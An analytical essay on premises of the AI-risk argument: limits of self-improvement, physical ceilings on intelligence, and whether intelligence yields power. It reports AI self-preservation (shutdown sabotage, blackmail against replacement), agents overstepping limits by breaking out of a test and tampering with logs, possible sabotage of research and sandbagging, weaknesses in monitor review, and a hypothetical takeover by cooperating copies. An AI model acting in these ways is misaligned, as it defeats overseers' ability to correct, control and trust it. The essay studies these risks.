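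In a talk on his 2008 paper, Omohundro said that systems will want to improve themselves, but that a change which subtly altered their goals would be very bad by their current standards.

AI1 could still have reason to build AI2. Suppose AI1 could make a million paper clips alone, while AI2 would make a hundred million if it shared AI1's goal and none if it didn't. If AI1 cares only about the expected number of paper clips, it should build AI2 whenever the chance of a shared goal is above 1%. Salib's conclusion therefore holds only if the chance is very low, the gain is smaller, or AI1 can wait. The last condition seems the most promising, because AI1 could build AI2 once it had learned to verify AI2's goal, and would lose only the extra production in the meantime. But an AI that expected people to replace it next month would not have time to wait.

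Salib's second premise is about the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor (making it share the AI's goals). Of the six possible orders, Salib initially rates the danger as high in the three where the AI can align a successor before it recognises the risk, because it would then never need to pause.

He thinks those orders are unlikely. Nearly everyone can understand why a more capable machine with different goals might be dangerous, but few people can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, a leading model when he wrote, could explain the risk but did not seem very good at machine learning research. So he expects AI to recognise the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and finally learn to align a successor. He predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if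 AIs have their way".

An AI that can explain a risk may still not act on it. Many AI researchers have publicly warned that AI could cause extinction and have kept building it. Salib attributes this to competition, since a company that stops cannot be sure its rivals will stop too.

His third premise is that AIs would handle this problem better. They might be able to show one another their code, exact copies might predict each other's choices, and at first there would be very few of them. They might also stop people from building stronger AI by corrupting data, adding bugs to the researchers' code or producing false results that lead to dead ends.

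This makes the argument much less reassuring. AI systems that secretly sabotaged research to protect their own goals would already be undermining human oversight, even if none became superintelligent. Salib takes the standard argument for AI risk as given and does not claim that his conclusion makes AI safe. He casts doubt on one route to superintelligence, but his argument assumes most of premise 4.

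### Gans's economic model

The economist Joshua Gans had earlier reached a related conclusion with a formal model. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a "jungle" economy, in which the strong simply take what the weak have. He ranks people by strength, s, from 0 to 1, and f(s) is the amount of resources that people of strength s hold. An AI can reach strength y by spending c(y). It can then take everything from everyone weaker, which leaves it with

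∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

to turn into paper clips. If a little more strength always brings in more than it costs, so that f(s) is greater than c′(s) for every s, the AI will keep gaining strength until it has taken everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. The specialist would use everything it could get to become more powerful. Since it would be stronger than the paper-clip AI, it would take that AI's resources too, and there would be no more paper clips. The paper-clip AI would foresee this and never switch the specialist on.

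Unlike Salib's AI, which avoids all self-improvement, Gans's would still switch on AIs that specialise in research, because it could withhold resources from them. The self-improvement loop could therefore run in Gans's model, and only the pursuit of power would stop. That depends on keeping research and power separate, which may be hard. For example, a research system that learned to find security flaws in other computers would have gained some power.

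Gans also acknowledges that the result fails if an AI can improve itself directly and commit its improved self to the original goal. He leaves open whether that is possible, so the model is best read as a list of conditions under which an AI would restrain itself.

### Ways around the problem

AI1 might learn to align AI2 before building it. Salib expects this to be about as hard for AI1 as aligning AI is for people, and he thinks people would have a real chance of solving the problem first. If alignment turned out to be easy, people would probably solve it soon too. But AI1 might have practical advantages, such as being able to experiment on thousands of copies of itself. And if AI1 succeeded first, people would be no safer, because AI2 would share AI1's goals rather than people's. On this reply, the pause that Salib predicts could happen but be short.

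AI1 could also improve itself in small steps, testing each version before going further. Each new version would be only slightly stronger, so the old one might still be able to stop it. But if each step has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, and the risks are independent, the chance of preserving it through a hundred steps is only about 37%. AI1 could improve those odds by comparing each version with the original and undoing any mistakes, but it would need a way to tell what a system values.

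AI1 could improve its abilities without changing the model itself, by writing better tools or running on faster chips. Salib agrees that better hardware would be relatively safe for an AI, though he thinks even a large increase in speed might change its priorities. He adds that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing. They would be less likely to notice if it rented more chips.

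Even if AI1 did not care about its own continuation, it could still fear AI2 because it could still care about its goal. Bostrom considers keeping a goal intact more fundamental than survival, especially for software that can easily copy itself. Salib likewise allows that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that perfectly shared its highest priorities. A system that cared about nothing beyond its current task would have no reason to fear a successor or to stop anyone switching it off once the task was done, so this reply weakens both Salib's argument and premise 4.

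The strongest practical problem for Salib's argument is that AI1 may not get to decide whether AI keeps improving. People already drive the self-improvement loop, and Salib concedes that they could push AI past the human level themselves and might use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals to do the research. Bales and colleagues doubt that reluctance in people or AI systems would stop the process permanently, because companies and governments have strong incentives to continue and no global organisation can enforce a halt. If a model refused to work on its successor, its developer would probably treat the refusal as a defect and retrain it. AI1's preferences would then matter only if it could resist the retraining or hide its reluctance.

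### What current models do

Experiments in 2025 found some of the behaviour that the instrumental argument predicts. In tests by Palisade Research, a non-profit, some of OpenAI's models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down before they had finished a set of problems. They occasionally did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Anthropic placed models from several developers in a fictional company that planned to replace them, and some tried to blackmail the executive responsible. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests.

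The 2025 experiments used artificial situations, and models may behave differently in ordinary use. Palisade's result might also come from training that rewards models for finishing tasks, rather than from any concern for survival. That would still fit the instrumental argument that a system can resist shutdown simply because it has something left to do.

The reluctance that Salib predicts is much less evident. Today's models can explain why a more capable successor might have different goals, yet they help build their successors when asked, as Claude does at Anthropic. Salib could reply that these models are still below human level at research, or that they lack lasting goals to protect. The second reply would also count against premise 4, at least for current models. Some models may be quietly holding back, but outside observers would find that hard to distinguish from a lack of ability.

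## Whether intelligence has an upper limit

Physics, mathematics and the available information limit how far any system could improve itself. Hardly anyone in this debate denies these limits, so intelligence is almost certainly bounded in the strict sense. But premise 2 requires only that the ceiling be far above the human level. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky uses the name "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of treating any limit as a low one. He points out that a supernova's heat is finite, but a fireproof suit would not save anyone standing near one.

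### Energy and computation

Some of the energy computers use is unavoidable. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

Erasure includes any step whose inputs cannot be worked out from its output. If a circuit adds two numbers and keeps only the total, 9, nobody can tell whether it started with 4 and 5 or with 2 and 7. The lost information leaves the computer as heat.

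A gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would power about 3.5 × 10^29 bit erasures a second. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that a simple arithmetic operation takes about ten erasures, which puts the limit at around 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, so they used roughly three million times the minimum energy.

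Forethought, a research non-profit, estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. With a gigawatt of power, 2025 chips could perform that many operations in 100 seconds, and chips at Landauer's limit could perform them 30,000 times a second. A machine that performs as many operations as a brain will not necessarily learn as much, but a shortage of energy will not keep machines at the human level.

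Landauer's limit is also somewhat flexible. The minimum energy is lower at lower temperatures, although refrigeration uses energy too. The limit applies only to steps that lose information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough of its intermediate results to run backwards, could in principle use less. Other limits are firmer. Light travels only about ten centimetres in one tick of a 3-gigahertz chip, so signals between distant parts of a very large computer are delayed. Ord adds that even a perfect system in our solar system could draw on only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and that expanding to others would be slow.

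### Forethought's estimates

Forethought measures the room for improvement in units of "effective compute", which counts better software and chips as extra computing power. It looks separately at the three loops that Davidson and colleagues describe.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Software | About 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | About 100-fold with the present kind of chip, 10^6-fold near Landauer's limit |
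| Chip production | About 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth, 10^14-fold with all the Sun's energy |

The gains multiply, so the total is about 10^23 on Earth and 10^32 with all the Sun's energy.

The production figure, a factor of 300,000, is the product of two possible increases. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. It also supposes that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures.

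The software figure is much more speculative. Forethought guessed that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29 operations to train, or 100,000 times as many as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. If each operation in training were as useful as one in the brain, training could become at least 100,000 times as efficient, a gain of five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The brain is probably not the best possible learner, since people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. Forethought allows another four to ten orders of magnitude for this, which brings the total to between nine and fifteen, and uses the midpoint of twelve.

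The top of that range is a million times the bottom. No record of past progress comes close to either end. Even the 700-fold saving for GPT-2 is just under three orders of magnitude. The comparison with one lifetime may also exaggerate how wasteful AI training is, because a language model learns from far more text than any person could read. Forethought published its figures as a rough research note and said it was "less confident in its methods and conclusions". The note also leaves out regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could slow progress long before physical limits did.

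A bigger difficulty is that effective compute does not measure intelligence. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make a system built with current methods good at everything, because developers have no clean way to score some kinds of work automatically.

Thorstad's point that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. Ord notes that the same history looks exponential if one measures the odds instead. A 10^12-fold gain in software might therefore bring an enormous improvement in thinking or a fairly modest one, and we cannot tell which from Forethought's figures.

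### Problems that more computing does not solve

Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no single computer program can solve every case. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program and waiting may not settle the question, because a program that hasn't stopped after a year might still stop tomorrow. Many individual cases are easy, and nobody has shown that people can solve the general problem either. Undecidability therefore limits people as well as machines, and does not put a ceiling on intelligence near the human level.

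Other problems can be solved, but the known methods take too long. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest route through a set of towns. With the best known method that guarantees the shortest route, each extra town roughly doubles the time needed. Since 2^20 is about a million, a computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more towns in the same time. Even Forethought's 10^23-fold gain would add only about 76.

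Most computer scientists think a much faster method for the travelling salesman problem is impossible, but nobody has proved it. They have proved that, for a version of chess played on boards of any size, the time needed to find perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board.

These results are about guaranteed, exact answers in the worst case, and people can often manage without those. In 2006 researchers found a route through a particular set of 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. For a map of nearly two million towns, they have a route that is at most 0.05% longer than the best possible one, a difference that would hardly matter to a haulage company. Similarly, a chess program can beat the world champion without playing perfectly.

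### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so better measurement helps little. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would keep the forecast useful for only about 20 more days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Measurements a million times as accurate would add about 40 days.

Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) describes these returns as logarithmic, and uses chaos to argue that even an unlimited intelligence could not do very well at some tasks. Two days is a fairly generous doubling time. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports 33 to 37 hours for several AI weather models. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would extend the forecast by only about two weeks.

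Even this simple model flatters real forecasting, because it assumes that small errors grow no faster than large ones. Clouds can change within minutes, while large pressure systems last for days, so a tiny error on the scale of a cloud grows very quickly. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, fitted an equation of this kind to published results from an American forecasting model. If E is the error as a fraction of its maximum, it grows at a rate of

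0.1 × E^(−0.63) per day

and a forecast that starts with an error of E₀ reaches the maximum after

(1 − E₀^0.63) / 0.063 days

A forecast with no measurable error at the start would therefore last only about 16 days. The table compares this with the simple model.

| Error at the start | Forecast lasts, if errors double every two days | Forecast lasts, if small errors grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the maximum | 6.6 days | 12.2 days |
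| 1% | 13.3 days | 15.0 days |
| 0.1% | 19.9 days | 15.7 days |
| 0.01% | 26.6 days | 15.8 days |
| Approaching zero | No limit | 15.9 days |

Cutting the error from 10% to 0.01% adds 20 days in the simple model but less than four in the other. Brisch and Kantz read their data off another team's graph, so the numbers are approximate.

Experiments with full weather models point to a similar limit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the useful range of forecasts at about ten days in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), up from seven about 30 years earlier. They ran the leading European model from starting states that differed by a tenth of today's typical error. After 15 days, the forecasts for northern Europe and North America were completely different. They concluded that measurements ten times as accurate would extend forecasts by up to five days, compared with 6.6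 days if errors doubled every two days.

One recent result suggests that the ceiling could be higher. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025, revised June 2026) adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its output matched what the weather had actually done. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days. But they could make the adjustments only because they already knew the outcome. The same starting conditions improved another AI model's forecasts by at most 21%, so part of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. GraphCast's grid is also too coarse to represent the small-scale processes in which errors grow fastest. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time to make a real forecast.

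### How much chaos limits a superintelligence

Pinball is chaotic, like the weather. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Measurements a thousand times as precise would let a player predict only four more bounces.

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods. They say much of this question is unsolved, and they accept that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to improve on human performance.

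That concession matters greatly for premise 2. In an online discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter objects that the title and the claim about room above humans are separate and can both be true. A sensible planner also avoids plans that depend on impossible predictions. For example, an airline doesn't need to know next month's weather if it can change its routes on the day.

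The post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out successful human planning, yet people live among chaotic systems and make plans that work. Chaos would keep a machine near the human level only if people had already found almost all the regularities there are to find, and scientific progress suggests they have not.

The post adds that one can sometimes control a system without being able to predict it. A double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. The post quotes the mathematician John von Neumann: "What we cannot predict, we shall control". Such control works well in the laboratory, but von Neumann also hoped that people would learn to control the weather, and they are still nowhere near doing so. How far control can replace prediction presumably depends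 on how much energy and access the controller has.

### Whether prediction runs out of data

A system might also reach a ceiling because it lacks information. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes this argument against Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion. He models a predictor with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

This gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before seeing the data. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if H is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of the data.

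Benthall identifies four ways to improve such a predictor. It could calculate more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect. It could work faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its prior, because the prior is what it believes before learning anything. It could get better data, but that requires interacting with the outside world. So a system that only rewrites its own program must eventually stop getting better at prediction.

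It is true that extra intelligence cannot extract information that the data don't contain. Suppose a system has to estimate how often an unfamiliar coin lands heads, using only a record of 100 flips. If the coin is roughly fair, the estimate will typically be off by about five percentage points. Reducing that error to half a point takes about 10,000 flips, however intelligent the system is.

However, a more intelligent system might ask to weigh the coin. Benthall's strict limits apply only to improvement by rewriting, and he lists data as unbounded in his table. An AI with an internet connection can read, buy measurements or ask people to run experiments. Data may become harder and harder to get, as Benthall suggests, but he doesn't regard his argument as decisive. The argument gives better evidence of a bottleneck than of where the upper limit is. Perfect Bayesian reasoning is too slow to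 carry out on most real problems, and existing AI systems fall far short of it, so they have plenty of room to learn more from the data they already have.

Simulation can also supply data when people know the rules. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, because a computer can apply the rules of Go perfectly and tell who won. Simulations of a living cell are much less reliable because biologists don't know all the rules.

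Predicting the shapes of proteins was an intermediate case. In 2017 Yudkowsky implied that a superintelligence could do it. Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many structures about as accurately as experiments could measure them. It was nowhere near a superintelligence, and it succeeded much sooner than many biologists had expected. But it had learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had determined experimentally over decades. The example supports both sides, because a better algorithm found a great deal that people had missed, but only by using data they had already collected.

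### Chollet's argument from the environment

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, took the argument about information further in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". As Yudkowsky quotes him, Chollet holds that all intelligence is specialised for a particular way of life, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. He also holds that much of what people call human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people.

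Chollet concludes that the environment, not the brain, now limits human intelligence. An AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a clever person. If he is right, improving the algorithm would not make a system far more intelligent than a human.

He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance when one averages over all possible problems. MIRI's reply uses the example of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace gives the probability of heads next time as

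(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, no rule could predict the next toss better than guessing. But a biased coin stays biased, and Laplace's rule soon detects the bias. The rule would miss a strict alternation of heads and tails, which a person would notice. So some methods are more general than others in a world with patterns, and the theorem doesn't imply that people are as general as a thinker can be.

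Yudkowsky's most effective reply is to ask why Chollet's arguments would not also show that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. Both species depend on their bodies and surroundings, but only humans have built rockets. He adds that the range of human ability is a poor guide to the possible range, since all human brains share one basic design. AlphaGo Zero worked out Go alone and then beat the best players, which no human could have done. The Go argument is less persuasive than the chimpanzee one because the rules of Go are the whole environment.

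Chollet also said that a future AI system, like a single person, would be unable to develop an AI greater than itself, and that only a whole civilisation could do so. By August 2026, by Anthropic's own ratings, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research under human supervision. This is closer to the ceiling he described than many people would have expected in 2017, but it doesn't refute him, because he could fairly say that thousands of AI agents working with human staff and shared tools are the kind of collective he had in mind.

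### How far above us the ceiling is

The case for a ceiling well above the human level rests partly on the brain's physical constraints. The brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Humans are also the first species on Earth able to do science, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were already close to the highest intelligence possible.

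Machines could surpass humans even if none ever had a better idea than the cleverest human. A system that thought as well as an excellent mathematician but a hundred times as fast could do a century of thinking in a year, and its copies could share what they learned far more quickly than people can. Having to wait for slow experiments might reduce this advantage.

The weaker claim is therefore very likely true for mathematics, programming and much of engineering. It is doubtful for long-range forecasts of the weather, and perhaps of what individual people will do. If performance on enough tasks has a low limit, no system could meet the usual definition of superintelligence, which covers nearly all cognitive tasks. But a system far better than people at designing machines and finding flaws in software could still be dangerous, even if it couldn't forecast the weather a month ahead.

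Whether today's methods can get near the ultimate ceiling is much less certain. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power. Training data also leaves out a lot of knowledge that people never put into words. A self-improvement loop could stall at any of these lower ceilings, or earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Physics gives no reason to expect a stall at the human level, but it doesn't rule one out.

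## Whether greater intelligence gives greater power

Very intelligent people often have little power. In July 1945, 70 scientists working on the atomic bomb signed physicist Leo Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before making the terms of surrender public. They understood the weapon better than almost anyone, but Truman probably never saw their petition.

Premise 3 is that enough extra intelligence would still give a system more power than humanity holds. The system might seize power by force or trickery, or people might hand power over bit by bit because the system makes better decisions than they do.

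### Seizing power

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI is supposed to produce one. A developer whose AI systems do its research pulls further and further ahead of its rivals. It then uses those systems to develop weapons and defences that nobody else can match, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or missile defences good enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

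Whether the gap keeps growing depends on the growth exponent, p. Suppose two developers follow the growth equation with the same numbers as before (k = 1, and A = 1 at the start), and one starts three months earlier than the other. If p = 1.5, the leader's systems are 1.3 times as capable when the second developer starts, and four times as capable a year and a half later. If p = 1, the ratio stays at about 1.3 throughout. If p = 0.5, it falls from about 1.3 to 1.15. A small lead therefore becomes an overwhelming one only if progress is faster than exponential, or if the leader finds a way to hold the others back. (A constant ratio might still be enough if the leader could build some decisive weapon first and used it at once.)

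Many of the people who expect a decisive advantage think a state will hold it. Amadori and colleagues point out that this assumes the state can control its own superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But better technology was only part of the reason Hernán Cortés won. When he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had already killed many of the city's defenders. The comparison is still worrying, because a system that planned well could also look for allies among its opponents' enemies.

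### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could defeat humanity even if no single system were cleverer than a capable person. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, assumes that the systems cooperate to overthrow people and leaves aside why they would.

Suppose a developer builds an AI in about 2036 that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. On Karnofsky's figures, the chips that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips and research how to run more copies on each chip.

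Chan and colleagues roughly estimate, based on existing computing power, that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. By comparison, the leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, and the whole world has around ten million.

But the copies would run on machines that people own and can unplug. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the copies, though he doesn't find it very comforting. He thinks they would need at least one place safe from shutdown. They might bribe, threaten or persuade people to rent servers for them, or fake their work so that a company believed its servers were making it money. Once such a base had enough weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. He expects the systems to behave well until then, as people living under a hated government often do until a revolt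 has a real chance.

A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep one another in check. Cold Takes answers that this doesn't help if the systems on every side cooperate against people. Copies of one model may well have similar aims, but to cooperate, systems from rival companies would have to find each other, communicate secretly and trust each other. They might have good reason to fear each other instead.

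Some recent evidence about cooperation comes from July 2026, when OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves on a fairly large scale without being asked. But these agents all belonged to one company and had similar tasks, so the incident is much weaker evidence that rival companies' systems would unite against people.

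### Handing power over

People might also lose power without any attack. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* breaks this possibility into five steps:

1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most of the decisions in which competence matters.
3. The systems also get to make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they are good enough to manipulate the situation.
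4. Once AI systems make most decisions, people no longer control the future.
5. A future that people don't control will be bad by human standards.

The systems might not even have to make better decisions, because cheaper or faster ones could have the same effect.

AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument, that owning far superior software doesn't generally seem to take away people's power. For example, a driver who follows a satnav at every turning still chooses the destination. Step 4 therefore depends on whether people still set the system's goals and can tell whether it is pursuing them, as well as on how many decisions it makes.

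The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compares people who rely on a more intelligent system to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult friends to advise him, and interviews and references don't show him which candidates would look after his interests. A driver will notice if the satnav leads to the wrong town, but the child may not find out for years that he has hired the wrong person, even though he legally owns the company throughout.

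The best current evidence on delegation comes from the AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "handoff" in which these companies give AI agents three parts of AI research: doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They think the companies are close to completely handing off doing the work.

Much of the review of AI agents' work has also been handed to AI. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people review at most about one in a million. Going by OpenAI's figures, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' transcripts are sent to a person for review. These figures cover dedicated safety review, and staff presumably also look at some of what their own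 agents produce. But there is little spare capacity for an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, checking them all at 50 a week would take nearly two years, though reviewers could probably work faster if they had to.

Review can also be slow even when the monitors work well. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run for another two and a half hours.

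The companies have handed over much less of the decision-making. People still set the broad direction of research and approve consequential steps such as releasing a model. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that formal approval will always be a real decision. They cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with those agents chose that option 86% of the time. Judging the agents' influence would also require knowing how often people choose the same option without an agent's advice.

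This is good evidence that people will hand over work quickly when it is profitable and competitors are doing the same. But it covers a few companies that understand AI unusually well and have unusually strong reasons to use it, so courts, armies and governments may be much slower to delegate. However, if these companies lost control of their research to AI agents, the agents could influence the design of systems that everyone else later relies on.

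### Humans and other animals

A popular argument for premise 3 is that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, so a machine more intelligent than humans would dominate humans. Grace (2022) disputes this account of history in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, arguing that humans became powerful largely because they share what they learn and accumulate it over generations.

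She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in the United States today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this to knowledge and tools that other people have built up, and to banks, markets and communications that let millions of strangers work together. Alice's greater intelligence gains her very little by comparison.

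The more intelligent species does not always rule the less intelligent one. Elephants are far cleverer than gnats but have no control over them. Among people, someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, by one estimate Grace uses.

One could reply that humans are so similar in ability that comparing them reveals little. Grace answers that the human range is wide in some fields. In chess, for example, computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not reach world-champion level until 1997. Her answer is reasonable for chess, but it doesn't settle what would happen with a mind far outside the human range.

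If she is right about history, a single system slightly cleverer than any human is much less dangerous than people often suppose. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time. One more genius, even an artificial one, probably would not have made it drastically faster.

But Grace's account strengthens Karnofsky's argument. If power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation, a large population of AI systems could have a great deal of both, because copies can share what they learn. Grace guesses that AI systems would easily beat people at absorbing humanity's accumulated knowledge and at coordinating. She adds that they may lack the unwritten knowledge that people pick up by living and working together.

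She also thinks the total amount of AI thinking matters. AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Twenty million artificial researchers would fall in between. Most of them might also be doing the work people gave them and putting little or no effort into gaining power.

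Grace's strongest argument is that people may not let AI systems gain power the way a person in a modern society does, by owning property, earning wages, voting and holding office. If a company sells its AI's work and keeps the money, the company gains power and the AI doesn't. These limits would restrain a system that had to gain power openly, but they would do less against one that stole money or used a human partner's bank account.

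### Power from other sources

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think of AI as a normal technology, argue that people should worry about power rather than intelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes their definition of power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. On this view, better AI makes people more powerful too.

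The reply objects that this is nearly true by definition, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people with AI. The people may eventually add nothing. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, he promoted games in which a person and a computer played as a team. For years he argued that such teams could beat the best computers playing alone, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless.

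Narayanan and Kapoor answer that machines excel at chess mainly because they are fast. They think that in many other areas, luck limits everyone and people already perform close to the best possible level. This is plausible for some kinds of forecasting, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that speed does not explain AI's recent success with protein structures and mathematical proofs.

The reply is that although the most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, they can hire clever people, and AI systems will be able to hire both people and other AI systems. But in that example the employer has the power, not the clever employees. At present people employ AI, which puts AI in much the same position as Szilard and his colleagues. The reply would be more convincing if AI systems controlled money of their own.

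Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, because organisations take decades to adapt to a new technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow adoption is a feature of institutions and is little guide to what AI will do to society over 50 years. Both points seem right, but they concern different periods. Slow adoption would delay the transfer of power to AI, though it evidently hasn't done so much inside AI companies, and it would give people more time to notice trouble.

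Physical constraints also slow technological progress. Chan and colleagues allow that even superhuman AI might not speed it up much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, arrange supplies of special materials and comply with regulations. A superintelligence could not design a reliable new weapon by thought alone if the design depended on facts that nobody had measured.

These obstacles slow some people more than others. Regulations hold back only those who obey them. AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but as Chan and colleagues point out, the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. AI's help with design could therefore benefit attackers more than defenders.

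It is also easier to destroy a society than to run one. A system that killed the people who operate power stations and chip factories would soon run out of electricity and spare parts, unless it had robots to replace them. Until it had such robots, a system that planned ahead would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working, though it could still try to control them.

Greater intelligence could also give some people power over others. Chan and colleagues argue that courts, elections and rival companies can restrain a powerful actor only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but would need fewer of them if AI did their jobs. AI would then increase human power but concentrate it among very few people.

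### Evidence from persuasion

AI systems that can't act in the physical world might persuade people to act for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI.

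In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted it. The last row comes from the second experiment.

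| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's extra shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

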